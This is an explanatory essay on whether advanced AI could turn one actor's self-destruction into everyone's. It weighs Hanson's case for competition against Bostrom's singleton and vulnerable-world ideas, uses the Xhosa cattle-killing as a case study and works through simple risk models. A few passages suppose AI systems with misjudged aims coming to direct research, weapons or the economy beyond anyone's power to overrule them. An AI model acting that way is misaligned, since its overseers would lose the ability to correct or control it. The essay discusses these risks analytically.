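# Would advanced AI make one actor's self-destruction everyone's? Centralised power, competing developers and Hanson's selection argument

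## The question and the ideas it needs

The economist Robin Hanson argues that competition among independent societies has protected humanity against self-destruction, because when one society ruins itself, others survive and take its place. Advanced AI could remove that protection in two ways. One company or government might use AI to gain control over everyone else, leaving no outsider to take over if it failed. Or several might stay independent, each with technology powerful enough to bring down the rest by accident. This matters for policy because many people who fear a reckless race between AI developers want a central authority to restrain it, while Hanson warns against a central authority over the whole world.

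Many of history's failures stayed local. In April 1856 Nongqawuse, a fifteen-year-old Xhosa girl in southern Africa, said the spirits of her ancestors had told her that if the Xhosa killed their cattle and stopped planting, the dead would rise and the spirits would sweep the European settlers into the sea. The Xhosa were then losing land to the settlers and herds to a lung disease, and all but a small minority obeyed. By early 1858 they had slaughtered more than 400,000 cattle, and about 40,000 people had starved. The Cape Colony and the neighbouring peoples who had taken no part survived. If a company or government commanding the most powerful AI in the world made a mistake as bad as that one, would its neighbours survive too?

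On his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson calls competition at the largest scales "our only robust solution to system rot and suicide". A single global government could decay or destroy itself, as any smaller one could, but it would have no rival to replace it.

The opposite worry is that if technology makes a weapon destructive enough and easy enough to build, each additional independent actor raises the chance of catastrophe, and one of them will eventually use it.

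The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), explores this through an invented history. He imagines that an atomic bomb could be made from a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery, rather than from several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult and expensive to produce. Most people would never build such a bomb, but some would, out of hatred or delusion or just to see what happened, and hundreds of such people could together wreck a civilisation. Bostrom calls those who would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves "the apocalyptic residual". A biological version would need far fewer people. If five semi-skilled people could spend a year making an agent that kills billions from a single release, Bostrom expects that civilisation would probably fall within a few years, unless states first gained much stronger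 powers of surveillance and global government. He leaves open whether any such technology is there to be discovered, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that none is.

Hanson replied in an Overcoming Bias post, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He doubted that small groups are becoming able to do more damage, and said he had not seen data showing such a trend for guns, germs, hacking or anything else. He quoted the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had found that a Kalashnikov rifle and a nuclear weapon are about equally lethal per dollar. This is somewhat reassuring about past weapons, but it is weaker evidence about weapons not yet invented, which are the ones Bostrom has in mind. Even opponents of central power give Bostrom's worry some weight. *Extreme power concentration*, by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, ranks such concentration among the world's most pressing problems.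 But it grants that a sole AI developer would feel no competitive pressure to skimp on safety, and that catastrophic misuse would be much less likely if only one actor had the dangerous capabilities.

### Actors, ruin and replacement

An *actor* is a state, company or other body that makes its own decisions and could ruin itself through them. Pakistan and Google are both actors. The world's car industry is not, because nobody makes decisions for the industry as a whole.

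*Self-destruction* is an actor's ruin through its own choices, as opposed to conquest or natural disaster. The Xhosa famine counts, despite the settlers and the cattle disease, because the decisive step was the Xhosa's own killing of their herds. Europeans' overrunning of indigenous peoples after learning to cross oceans does not count. Bostrom observes that inventions made elsewhere have destroyed several civilisations, but that no civilisation seems so far to have been destroyed by its own inventions.

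An actor can destroy itself deliberately, by mistake or gradually, and Hanson's argument applies to all three. Deliberate self-destruction is the rarest. One reader of Overcoming Bias objected to Hanson that no suicidal cult had ever come close to taking over a country. Another recalled that Hitler, near the end, considered mass destruction for Germany itself.

Disastrous errors are much easier to find. The Xhosa who killed their cattle expected plenty, but famine followed. Experts with good equations make such errors too. Before the Castle Bravo test of 1954, American scientists calculated that their new hydrogen bomb would yield 6 megatons, or at most 8. They had assumed that only one of the two kinds of lithium in it would react. Both did, the bomb yielded 15 megatons, and the fallout poisoned islanders downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The United States survived that mistake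 easily, but the method of calculation did not guarantee its survival.

A society can decay slowly without making any single decision that anyone would recognise as fatal. In another post, *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson imagines a capable world government that aims to preserve itself and please its residents. It blocks rivals from rising while humanity shrinks comfortably toward extinction through cultural drift, his term for change in a culture's values that selection no longer corrects. A decaying society's neighbours have generations to notice and choose another way, but they might have only minutes if the failure is an error with a powerful enough technology.

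*Total loss* is the destruction or permanent crippling of civilisation as a whole, with no surviving group able to recover. Bostrom sets a lower threshold for what he calls the devastation of civilisation, which is the death of 15 per cent of the world's people (more than 1.2 billion today) or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Survivors might rebuild after either. In *Robin Hanson*, a 2022 episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, Hanson judged that even a nuclear war would not destroy humanity or end its prospects of expanding. In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller wondered whether a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, which would have been a total loss. His colleagues' calculations ruled this out, and the first nuclear test, in 1945, proved them right. Bostrom considers it lucky that physicists made their mistake when calculating the yield of the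 Castle Bravo bomb rather than in this calculation.

*Selection among actors* is the process by which actors that have not ruined themselves replace those that have. It can be violent, as when Vietnam invaded Cambodia and ended the rule of the Khmer Rouge, which had murdered about a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) also lists gentler routes. A stagnating state falls behind its competitors, some of its people emigrate, foreign inventions filter in, and the example of more flourishing societies inspires reform or revolution. All of these need an outside world in better shape.

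Selection favours whatever survives, which may not be what anyone values. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes a possible future in which people run as software copies of their own minds and compete for work. Copies that hand over arithmetic, then language, then personal decisions to cheaper specialised programs outcompete those that refuse, and the result could be a rich economy with no conscious being in it. Bostrom uses this scenario, which he does not present as a prediction, to argue that a long record of progress under competition is not good grounds for expecting more.

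Bostrom coined the term *singleton* for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and it controls major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, and a superintelligent machine that nobody could overrule would all qualify. The United Nations does not, since it cannot compel the great powers. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, and he sees advantages in one, such as an end to arms races. He also concedes a point Hanson insists on, that if a singleton goes bad, the whole civilisation goes bad. He suggests that a good singleton might reduce this risk by keeping a variety of societies inside itself. That would help against local failures, but the singleton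 could still end the variety if it chose to.

### Concentrated power and centralised control

Power is concentrated when few actors hold it, and control is centralised when one body decides for everyone. Either can exist without the other. During the Cold War, power was concentrated in the United States and the Soviet Union, which together had amassed some 70,000 nuclear warheads by 1986, but control was not centralised, because neither could decide for the other. A democratic world republic would centralise control while spreading power over billions of voters, and a single bad decision could still bind all of them.

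Hanson's argument is about central control, because it turns on whether anyone outside the mistake is left to carry on. Much of the case against concentrated power rests on other grounds, such as tyranny and injustice, and would hold even if several tyrants survived side by side. The distance between the two conditions can be long. 80,000 Hours points out that no institution today makes all of the important decisions, so a group that seized even the most powerful government would still be far from deciding for the world. (How a small group might get that far is a subject in itself.)

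Something close to central control can also arise without a central authority. Hanson said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that countries regulate aviation, nuclear power, medical experiments and the radio spectrum in much the same way, because their elites belong to one community and want one another's respect. If nearly two hundred governments copy the same mistaken policy, their formal independence doesn't protect anyone from the mistake. Bostrom's definition of a singleton allows for an extreme version of this, in which all advanced cultures converge on the same values and so form a singleton without any government.

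### Who could fail

A frontier developer is a company or state project that builds the most capable AI models. Which models qualify changes as AI improves, so laws define them by the amount of computation used in training. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining frontier model*, gives the thresholds as 10^25 operations in the European Union and 10^26 in California and New York. In late November 2026 Parekh (2026), in *AI*, called the frontier "a two-horse race" between Anthropic and OpenAI. He scored their models equally and put their annual revenue rates at about $81 billion and $70 billion, and their commitments to buy computing at $895 billion and $750 billion. In August the Chinese outlet TMTPost, in *四位掌权者，四种命运* ("Four holders of power, four fates"), had counted four American giants, adding Google and xAI, which has merged with the rocket company SpaceX. The developers' systems now work as agents,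 which carry out long tasks with little supervision. Benaich (2026), in *The State of AI Report 2026*, reports that agents are doing valuable work in software and science and that AI is helping to build AI. Agents also help to prove mathematical theorems and, by Parekh's account, find software flaws faster than people can. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, reported that in the first week of December the US National Security Agency urged immediate upgrades to cryptographic standards after new disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic.

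The concern is what these companies' systems may soon be able to do and who will direct them. Wealth alone brings none of the companies close to ruling the world, since even $81 billion a year is less than a tenth of one per cent of world output.

A developer could be the actor that fails, for example by handing its research to AI systems whose aims it had misjudged. A state could fail by giving such systems control of its weapons, or by seizing a developer's models and using them badly. An AI system could also be the actor, if it made its own decisions and nobody could overrule it. 80,000 Hours expects that once AI runs the economy, government and military, the systems' goals will become the main force shaping the future, whether a person chose those goals or a training error produced them.

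These actors are hard to count because some are under the control of others. An AI system runs on a developer's computers, and the developer answers to a state. Hashim and colleagues describe three bills before the US Congress that would let the government block dangerous models. One would require approval before any release of an advanced model, which in their view would effectively write the Trump administration's current practice into law. If four American developers all need the same official's approval to release a model, they are closer to one actor than to four in decisions about release. They still choose separately what to train and how to use it internally, and a serious failure could begin there too.

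Whether AI would make one actor's self-destruction everyone's depends on four quantities. The first is the number of independent actors, because if a singleton fails, nobody is left to carry on. The second is the spill-over share, the fraction of one actor's self-destructions that would destroy everyone else too. It is zero for failures like the Xhosa famine and one for failures like a bomb that sets fire to the atmosphere. The third is the common-cause share, the fraction of failures that come from a cause striking all actors at once, such as a hidden flaw in a training method that every developer uses. Actors can fall together this way even when none of them harms the others. Hanson explained the difference on the podcast in terms of descendants. A risk that strikes only some of them leaves the others as insurance, while a risk that strikes all of them can leave none. The fourth quantity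 is each actor's own chance of failing, which competition may lower by punishing small mistakes early, or raise by rewarding whoever takes the least care.

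## Hanson's argument that competition guards against self-destruction

Hanson's argument has four premises: large organisations decay, and occasionally one destroys itself; no known internal design reliably prevents this; where organisations compete, sounder ones replace those that fail; and a world government would have no competitor. If all four hold, a world government's failure would be hard to avoid over a long enough time, and it would be final.

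Hanson worries about this partly because he thinks a world government is likely sooner or later. He wrote on Overcoming Bias that people are eager to decide their future collectively. He also fears that a world government would stop people from settling other worlds.

### Why organisations decay

Hanson collects his evidence for decay, which he calls rot, in the post *Will World Government Rot?*. Software is his clearest case. Programmers add features to a large program and adapt it to new machines and customers, and their haphazard changes tie together parts that used to be separate, which makes each later change harder. Reorganising the code helps for a while, but the owners almost always end up replacing the program with one written from scratch. Legal systems also grow more tangled with age, older companies grow more slowly than young ones, and empires rise and fall.

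Yet the larger systems these things belong to often improve. Animals die and most species dwindle, but life as a whole spreads into new habitats. Companies grow rigid, but industries with many companies keep innovating. As Hanson writes in *What Makes Stuff Rot?*, "Life grows, but living things die". He does not claim to know whether global institutions would behave more like a biosphere or a single animal. He worries that they face little outside competition. If they also suppressed internal dissent, they could last a very long time in a decayed state and hold back everyone under them.

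The evidence for this pattern is uneven. Hanson cites a study which found that companies' chance of dying does not depend on their age, so they seem to slow down without becoming more fragile. States may be different, since a 2023 paper by Marten Scheffer and colleagues, which Hanson later added as a reference, found that premodern states became more vulnerable as they aged. Hanson also cites two economics papers for the claim that innovation suffers when very few firms dominate an industry. Both concern an "inverted U", in which innovation peaks at a middling level of competition and falls off towards either extreme. That is a reason to keep several rivals, but not as many as possible.

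Hanson also leaves open whether good design could prevent rot. He ends *Will World Government Rot?* by asking whether it would be enough to keep global institutions simple and modular, with few parts depending on one another. So the premise that no internal design is reliable reflects what is known now, and someone could still find a reliable one. Even then, better government might have the drawback of replacing competition. In *Dangers of Competent Governance*, Hanson suggests that societies competed so much in the past partly because their governments were too weak to do so.

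### A thousand months in a row

Self-destruction can also be sudden, without the warning that decay gives. An argument on Hanson's blog about this sudden kind starts with a person's moods. Suppose your mood changes every month, and you die in any month when it turns suicidal. To live 83 years, you need about 1,000 months in a row without a suicidal mood. You have a better than even chance of that only if the risk each month is below about 1 in 1,400. In general, anyone who faces a constant risk *p* in each period survives *n* periods with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls towards zero as *n* grows, however small *p* is.

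One reader of the blog applied the calculation to a world government. He assumed that the government would have to remain suicidal for a whole year before it could destroy itself, and he gave it the yearly suicide rate of individual people, 13.42 per 100,000. On those assumptions, it has a 99.99 per cent chance of surviving its first year, a 98.67 per cent chance of lasting a century, and only a 26.1 per cent chance of lasting 10,000 years.

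The suicide rate of individuals has no connection to the behaviour of governments, so the 26.1 per cent is an illustration, not a forecast. The figure also depends heavily on the assumption that the risk never changes. If the same government halved its yearly risk every century, its chance of surviving for ever would be about 97 per cent. If the risk grew as the government aged, its chance of surviving would be lower than the reader calculated. The premise about decay therefore matters a great deal, because a decaying government is unlikely to keep getting safer.

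Other readers objected that governments change their minds much more slowly than individuals do. One argued that in the United States a new public mood would have to last about four years to win a majority in Congress, and that public opinion tends to shift within limits rather than swing to extremes. Another asked why a world government would build a device that let one person destroy the world in a second. The nuclear powers keep such weapons ready because they fear one another, and a world government would have nobody to deter.

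These are good objections to a story about suicidal moods, but they are weaker against mistakes. Elections could not have prevented the physics error in the Castle Bravo test, because voters had no way of knowing about it. A world government would also need armed forces to enforce its decisions, as one reader pointed out, so it could harm its own population.

### What an outside rival adds

The same arithmetic shows that when there are two societies, most of the protection comes from rebuilding one that fails. Suppose each has the reader's yearly risk of 13.42 per 100,000, they never fail together, and neither one's failure harms the other. If a failed society is never replaced, the chance that at least one lasts 10,000 years is about 45 per cent, which is not much better than the 26 per cent for a single society. If people from the surviving society rebuild the failed one within a century,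 the chance that the pair lasts 10,000 years rises above 96 per cent, because total loss now requires the second society to fail before the first is rebuilt.

Rivals can also put pressure on a bad government long before it collapses. Writing on Econlib in 2005, the economist Bryan Caplan argued that succession is the weak point of totalitarian states. To last, such a state needs new leaders who still believe in it. But as long as freer countries exist, it must either expose its future leaders to demoralising foreign influences or fall dangerously behind. Caplan concluded that, politically, "the great danger is movement in the direction of world government". The law professor Ilya Somin, writing for the Cato Institute, similarly argues that ordinary people could not "vote with their feet" against a government that ruled everywhere.

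Hanson extends this argument to the very long run in his concern about space settlement. On the Lex Fridman Podcast he said that a central authority could still control the whole solar system, since it could punish a rebellious colony around Neptune by throwing rocks at it. Colonies around other stars would be out of reach. They could change into anything and might come back as competitors, so a government that valued having ended war and severe competition would have a reason to forbid them. If the solar system held a thousand independent political units, settlement would happen as long as one of them was willing and able. Hanson expects many people to like the centralised future, though he would recommend against it. He thinks humanity will face the choice some time in the next ten million years, perhaps in the next thousand.

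If it takes only one willing party to settle the stars, the same is true of setting off the home-made bomb in Bostrom's thought experiment. Independent actors can do more of what a central authority would have stopped, including things it would have been right to stop.

This is why several readers argued, against Hanson, that a world government would make humanity safer. They said that war between states is the main cause of mass killing, and that a world government would abolish states. The view is old, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government*, some proponents see a single political authority as the definitive solution to war and weapons of mass destruction. Hanson accepts that global governance can suppress war between states, but replies that it risks a greater loss. He expects humanity to recover from a nuclear war, though this might take 10,000 or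 100,000 years, while global governance could stop humanity from expanding at all.

However, Hanson's own reasoning about war implies that danger accumulates in a divided world as well as a united one. He thinks a nuclear war is unlikely in the next fifty years but likely eventually, because the risk adds up over 500 or 5,000 years. He also notes that the few largest wars do most of the damage, so a long quiet spell is poor evidence of safety. Hanson prefers the divided world because he expects its worst disaster to leave survivors. That reason would no longer hold if some future weapon left none.

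Hanson also argues that competition has governed life on Earth for about four billion years and has come nowhere near destroying everything of value. This record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, since nobody would be here to observe it if it had ended badly. And for nearly all of that time, no competitor had the means to destroy all the others.

### The Xhosa cattle-killing

The movement that Nongqawuse began in 1856 is a useful test of Hanson's argument, because historians have documented both the society that ruined itself and the neighbours that did not. *The Central Beliefs of the Xhosa Cattle-Killing* (Peires, 1987) traces the trouble to a shipment of Friesian bulls that brought lungsickness, a cattle disease, to the Cape coast in 1853. The disease spread along the ox-wagon routes and reached Xhosa country by early 1855. Quarantine did not work because animals could carry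 the disease for many months without symptoms. The chief Phatho lost 2,400 of his 2,500 cattle.

The Xhosa had just lost a war when the disease arrived. British troops had burned their crops and seized their cattle between 1850 and 1853, and a new governor, Sir George Grey, was placing magistrates over the chiefs. The Xhosa commonly explained disasters by witchcraft or by their own wrongdoing. They had already executed several supposed witches, but the cattle kept dying. Some owners were slaughtering animals before the disease could take them, and by late 1855 at least five prophets were telling people to kill the rest. Peires argues that these conditions made destroying a tainted herd to make way for a clean one seem necessary and believable to most Xhosa.

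The first date Nongqawuse gave for the dead to rise was mid-August 1856. When they did not, she and her uncle Mhlakaza blamed the people who had kept their cattle, saying that the new herds could not appear until the last of the old ones was dead. *'Soft' Believers and 'Hard' Unbelievers in the Xhosa Cattle-Killing* (Peires, 1986) treats this as the crucial step, because it made each failure a reason to kill more cattle. The believers put such pressure on the unbelievers that the country came close to civil war. Further dates passed in November, January and February, and the movement ended only after a final disappointment in May 1857. By then about 85 per cent of Xhosa men had killed their cattle. 40,000 people starved, at least as many left home in search of food, and the Cape government gave nearly all the remaining Xhosa land to white settlers and its African clients.

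Divided authority and open opposition did not prevent self-destruction among the Xhosa. The king, Sarhili, had little practical power over the chiefs, the chiefs had no standing armies, and each homestead decided for itself whether to slaughter its cattle. Some of the most influential men in the kingdom spoke against the prophecies. Belief in the prophecies still survived four public failures in seven months.

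But the cattle-killing stopped at the edge of Xhosa society. The Mfengu, who were allies of the Cape Colony, reported losing 90 per cent or more of their cattle to lungsickness, and virtually all of them refused to kill the rest, even those who lived under Xhosa chiefs. The disease later spread across Africa, and Peires knows of no other place where it led people to destroy their own food. Among the Xhosa, only the chiefdom of Anta took no part at all, and the disease never reached its herds in the mountains.

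Another objection from Hanson's readers is that most mass suicides in history have followed defeat in war. In 1802, former slaves in Guadeloupe blew themselves up rather than submit to French troops. A world government would have no foreign enemy to lose to, so it might be safe from this kind of despair. The Xhosa had also been defeated, but Peires found that losses in the war do not explain who killed their cattle. Sarhili, Phatho and Mhala, three chiefs who had lost no land in the war, led the movement, while the Ngqika Xhosa, who had lost the most, lagged behind. Defeat made the whole society more desperate but did not determine what any particular chief would do. Even without foreign enemies, a world government could face a civil war, and the losing side might hold weapons that could reach everyone.

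The word "self-destruction" is disputed. According to eNCA's *Colonial narratives*, the historian JJ Klaas rejects the colonial picture of mass delusion or suicide and believes the Xhosa killed their cattle to halt the cattle disease. If Klaas is right, they were attempting something like a cull, which would still be self-destruction by mistake.

The aftermath fits his argument less well. The survivors who took over Xhosa land did so because they were stronger and lived next door, not because they had better institutions for avoiding delusion. Their own conquests had also helped drive the Xhosa to despair. So although competition kept people alive in the region, it also made one group there more likely to fail.

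### Cultural drift

In recent years Hanson has come to believe that much of this protection has already gone, even without a world government. He said at a 2024 conference that he was "scared, because this is a really big fundamental problem", according to *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*. He explained his theory of cultural drift at length to the podcast host Ivan in *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*.

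Hanson argues that humans prosper because they copy useful behaviour from one another, and because groups with harmful customs used to shrink or disappear. He pictures each culture as a point on a map, and the region where cultures thrive moves as technology and circumstances change. A single culture may drift out of that region, but humanity does well as long as some cultures are inside it at any time and can grow to replace those that are lost. Whether this works depends on four conditions, and Hanson thinks all four have worsened since about 1700.

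| Condition | Around 1700 | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Number of separate cultures | Hundreds of thousands of peasant communities | One or two hundred national cultures, and on many matters a single elite culture |
| Penalty for harmful customs | Famine, disease, war and absorption by neighbours | Cultures rarely die; differences in birth rates are the main pressure left |
| Speed at which circumstances change | World economy doubles in about 1,000 years | World economy doubles in under 20 years |
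| Speed at which cultures change themselves | Slow, because people tried to keep to custom | Fast, because activists and youth movements set out to change things |

Cultures merged in two stages. In the nineteenth century, nation-states forced peasant communities to share a language, schools and a market. In the twentieth, the educated elites of those nations grew more alike. Much of the remaining variety is in food, clothing and festivals. Hanson considers this variety shallow because it hardly affects whether a society lasts. Marriage, child-rearing and the regulation of new technology matter much more, and he sees societies converging on these.

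One objection is that today's connected world is the most inventive there has ever been. Hanson remarked on the Fridman podcast that large integrated economies do better than small fragmented ones. His answer is that evolution works on two levels. A big company can spread a good idea quickly across its many divisions, and does this better than a small one. But some things have to be the same throughout the company, such as its rules on documentation or dismissal, and those improve mainly when one company beats another. Similarly, a worldwide culture is excellent at improving things that individuals may vary, such as phones and business methods, but poor at improving norms that everyone has to share. Hanson's example is the sale of organs for transplant, which by his account only Iran allows. If the rest of the world is wrong about this, the only evidence comes from one country's experience.

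Hanson expects the result to resemble the fall of Rome. Birth rates stay low, population peaks and then shrinks, the economy shrinks too, and innovation nearly stops. Small groups with many children then become dominant. He names the Amish and the Haredim, who are strictly Orthodox Jews, and compares them with the early Christians, who by his account doubled in number every twenty years for three centuries. The Amish number about 400,000. If they doubled every twenty years, they would reach about 410 million in two centuries and 13 billion in three. The "couple centuries" he gives them to become dominant would therefore be enough only if most other populations had shrunk a great deal.

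Hanson told Ivan that he doesn't think extinction is the main risk. He fears losing open inquiry, democracy and equality between the sexes, perhaps for a long while. His forecast depends on selection still working, since outsiders with different customs replace the culture that has failed. It would become a forecast of extinction only if the failing culture could suppress those outsiders, which would take something like a world government.

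Ivan's follow-up essay, *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, accepts that modern culture is badly adapted but doubts that the collapse will happen. The economist Charles Jones, whose model of a shrinking population Hanson relies on, wrote that his results "are not a forecast". Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, two leading scholars of cultural evolution, think that universities and other specialised institutions have made invention depend less on population size. Hanson replies that Boyd probably does not know the relevant economics. He does accept, however, that cheap enough human-level AI could keep innovation going as the population fell. That seems less remote now that AI systems prove theorems and help to build other AI systems. Readers of his blog have also suggested that the rise of China and the splitting of the internet are already reversing the trend towards one culture. Hanson answers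 that such trends fluctuate, but that the movement towards integration is clear over centuries.

Ivan's essay considers several remedies and finds an obstacle to each. Governments could encourage unusual communities, but the children would join the majority culture unless those communities were very closed, and most people dislike closed communities. States could try to direct their own cultures, but past attempts have mostly failed, often terribly. Hanson suggests letting profit-seeking firms compete to provide government, or even to raise children. This would restore variety and selection, but he admits that most people hate the idea.

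### Can selection work among so few?

If Hanson is right about drift, his argument for competition has a problem. Natural selection is powerful when there are many competitors, they differ, and failures are common. The world has about two hundred states, only a few of them great powers, and states seldom disappear. When asked for a modern culture that selection had removed, Hanson named the Austrian empire after the First World War and said there had not been many others since. When Ivan pointed out that conservatives and progressives still differ in ways that affect birth rates, Hanson replied that having two cultures instead of one is a small difference compared with the hundreds of thousands there used to be. By the same reasoning, two superpowers or four companies may be too few for selection to be powerful.

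Competition improves the competitors over time, and it also protects against the loss of all of them. Improvement by selection needs many competitors and many failures, but protection can work with very few, as the calculation with two societies showed, provided that they do not fail together and that the survivor can rebuild. So a world of three or four independent powers might be badly adapted and slow to improve, but still much harder to destroy than a world with one.

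Survivors can also learn from what happens to others. A gene spreads only as its carriers reproduce, but a government can copy a successful neighbour within a few years, or avoid a policy that has just ruined one. Hanson puts much of his hope in this kind of learning, and he usually advises escaping a bad state of affairs by trying promising ideas on a small scale and letting others copy what works. In October 2026 he wrote that unless people find ways to drive adaptation "besides mass death and fragmentation", civilisations may keep falling and rising indefinitely.

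However, learning from a failure depends on understanding it, and the cattle-killing suggests that this can be hard. Grey and the colonial historians blamed the Xhosa chiefs, who they said had plotted to start a war. When Peires was writing, 130 years later, most Xhosa blamed Grey, who they believed had tricked their ancestors. Neither explanation accounts for why the Mfengu, who came through the same epidemic, did not destroy their herds.

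## When many actors lower the danger and when they raise it

Ten independent governments could be much safer than one or much more dangerous, depending on what happens to the other nine when one of them ruins itself. A small model illustrates the point at which ten become more dangerous than one. Nobody has measured the quantities in it, and the values below are round numbers that keep the arithmetic simple.

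### Building the model

Suppose there are *n* actors, each with a chance *q* of destroying itself in any decade, and newcomers replace any failed actor before the next decade starts. All are lost only if every actor fails in the same decade, and if the failures are independent, the chance of that is *q*^*n*. For ten actors with a 1 per cent chance each, this is 10^−20. A world that ran this risk every decade for as long as the universe has existed would have about one chance in 70 billion of ending.

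Now suppose that any failure kills everyone. Civilisation survives the decade only if every actor does, so the chance of total loss is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. For the same ten actors it is 9.6 per cent, nearly ten times the risk from one actor alone. Adding actors therefore raises the danger when failures spread, although it lowers the danger when they stay local.

Most real cases presumably lie somewhere between. Let *b* be the common-cause share, for failures that strike all actors at once, and *s* the spill-over share, for failures that begin with one actor and destroy the rest. All other failures stay local. A common cause strikes with chance *q*·*b* per decade, however many actors there are. A spill-over can begin with any of the *n* actors, so its chance is about *n*·*q*·*s*. For small *q*, the chance of total loss is therefore roughly

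*q*(*b* + *n*·*s*).

The formula leaves out the chance that every actor suffers a local failure in the same decade, which is tiny unless there are only two or three actors.

If a singleton destroys itself, the loss is total. When *Q* is its chance of doing so per decade, divided power is safer only if *q*(*b* + *n*·*s*) is below *Q*. The table compares ten actors with a singleton when *q* and *Q* are both 1 per cent.

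| Case | Chance of total loss per decade | Chance of surviving 100 decades |
|---|---|---|
| Ten actors, all failures separate | 10^−20 | Practically certain |
| Ten actors, *b* = 10%, no spill-over | 0.1% | 90% |
| Ten actors, *b* = 10%, *s* = 5% | 0.6% | 55% |
| Singleton | 1% | 37% |
| Ten actors, *b* = 10%, *s* = 20% | 2.1% | 12% |
| Ten actors, every failure kills everyone | 9.6% | 0.004% |

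The biggest jump is between the top two rows. If a tenth of failures have a shared cause, the chance of total loss rises by a factor of 10^17, and adding actors cannot bring it back down. Anyone who multiplies small probabilities to show that a divided world is safe assumes the failures are independent.

Spill-over raises the danger further down the table. With *b* at 10 per cent, ten actors are as dangerous as the singleton when *s* is only about 9 per cent. At that level, a world with ten actors is no safer than a world with one ruler, even though ten out of every eleven self-destructions harm nobody else.

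Even when division lowers the danger, adding more actors can raise it again. With *b* at 10 per cent and *s* at 5 per cent, the chance of total loss per decade is 1 per cent for one actor, about 0.2 per cent for two, 0.6 per cent for ten and 1 per cent again for eighteen. Most of the protection comes from having a second actor. A third lowers the risk further only if fewer than about one failure in a hundred spills over.

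The answer depends just as much on *Q*. If a world government were careful enough to reduce its own risk to 0.3 per cent, ten actors with a 5 per cent spill-over share would be twice as dangerous as that government. If the lack of outside pressure let its risk rise to 3 per cent, ten actors would be safer even with a 20 per cent spill-over share. So two people who agree about how far disasters spread could still disagree about world government because one trusts it more.

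### Separate and shared gambles

Hanson's remark that some descendants can insure others comes from theory about which attitudes to risk survive in the long run. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said that evolution should favour caution about correlated risks, which affect all of one's descendants together, and near-indifference to uncorrelated ones. He said the same analysis applies to managers of competing investment funds.

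Suppose each member of a lineage takes a gamble once per generation, with a 0.9 chance of leaving three offspring and a 0.1 chance of dying with none. On average the lineage grows 2.7-fold per generation, whether its members share a single draw or each draw separately.

Suppose each member of a lineage has a 10 per cent chance of dying childless and otherwise leaves three offspring. If all the members of a generation share one draw, perhaps because they depend on the same harvest, the lineage has a 35 per cent chance of lasting ten generations and a 0.5 per cent chance of lasting fifty. If each member draws separately, a single founder has about a 90 per cent chance of starting a lineage that never dies out. The chance of eventual extinction, *x*, is the chance that the founder dies childless plus the chance that it leaves three lines that all end, so *x* = 0.1 + 0.9*x*^3, and the solution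 is about 0.101. Nearly all the danger is in the first generation, because the lineage soon has so many members that they are not likely to all die childless.

A cautious lineage that refuses the gamble always doubles. The gamblers usually outgrow it when their draws are separate, because 2.7 is more than 2, but when they share a draw, they will all eventually die and only the cautious lineage will remain. Hanson calls the right attitude to shared risks "logarithmic", which means valuing every doubling of one's descendants equally. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so on this scale no amount of expected growth makes up for any chance of losing everyone.

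This supports Hanson's tolerance of local disasters. A world of separate societies can survive many reckless experiments if each society risks only its own future. The risks are no longer separate when one cause can ruin several societies or when one society's disaster can spread to others.

But evolution is unlikely to have made anyone suitably careful about risks to the whole world. Caution spreads when cautious lineages outlive reckless ones. If all of humanity takes one gamble together and loses, no cautious lineage is left to pass on its habits. A world government, or a group of companies using the same dangerous technology, would have to work out the need for caution by reasoning.

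### How long a world of potential destroyers lasts

*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) covers the bottom row of the table, where every failure kills everyone, in more detail. It models how long a civilisation could last once many people had the means to end it. Sotos, a physician in the California National Guard, was trying to explain why astronomers find no sign of other civilisations. If *n* actors each have a yearly chance *p* of using such a weapon, and the first use is always fatal, civilisation survives *y* years with probability (1 − *p*)^(*n*·*y*). The median survival time is about 0.7/(*n*·*p*) years, so multiplying the number of actors by ten divides that time by ten.

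For nuclear weapons, Sotos puts *n* at about two, the leaders of the United States and Russia. For a future biological weapon, he used the number of people who had written five or more papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015, which was nearly 180,000 according to PubMed, a database of biomedical research. If each of them had a one in ten million chance per year of ending civilisation, the median survival time would be about 39 years. If the number of actors grows by 1 per cent a year, a median survival time of 600 years falls to about 190.

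These figures are alarming mainly because of what Sotos assumes. Writing five papers on genetics is a long way from being able to kill billions of people, and the technique he has in mind does not exist yet. He also assumes the weapon never fails once someone uses it. But the model shows why defences matter. Someone no longer counts towards *n* if an existing vaccine would stop their pathogen, so a good enough vaccine could remove thousands of potential destroyers without anyone having to find or watch them. Sotos also counts settled planets as separate civilisations, since one attack would be unlikely to kill them all, but he expects the dangerous biology to arrive before the settlements.

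### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom suspects that technology may eventually put the world near the bottom of the table. His vulnerable world hypothesis holds that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has first left the "semi-anarchic default condition" it is in today. In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns, and no one can reliably make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. People's motives also vary widely enough to include his apocalyptic residual.

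Bostrom's main illustration is the home-made atomic bomb, which he calls "easy nukes". He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million, or more than 8,000 people worldwide, would use such a bomb and could not be deterred. The method would not stay secret for long. A physicist who discovered it could persuade colleagues to stop publishing only by telling them why, which would spread the secret. Someone would also eventually publish the design in the sincere belief that openness was safer. Bostrom and others call this the unilateralist's curse. When many people can each take a step alone, the one whose judgement is most mistaken decides whether it happens.

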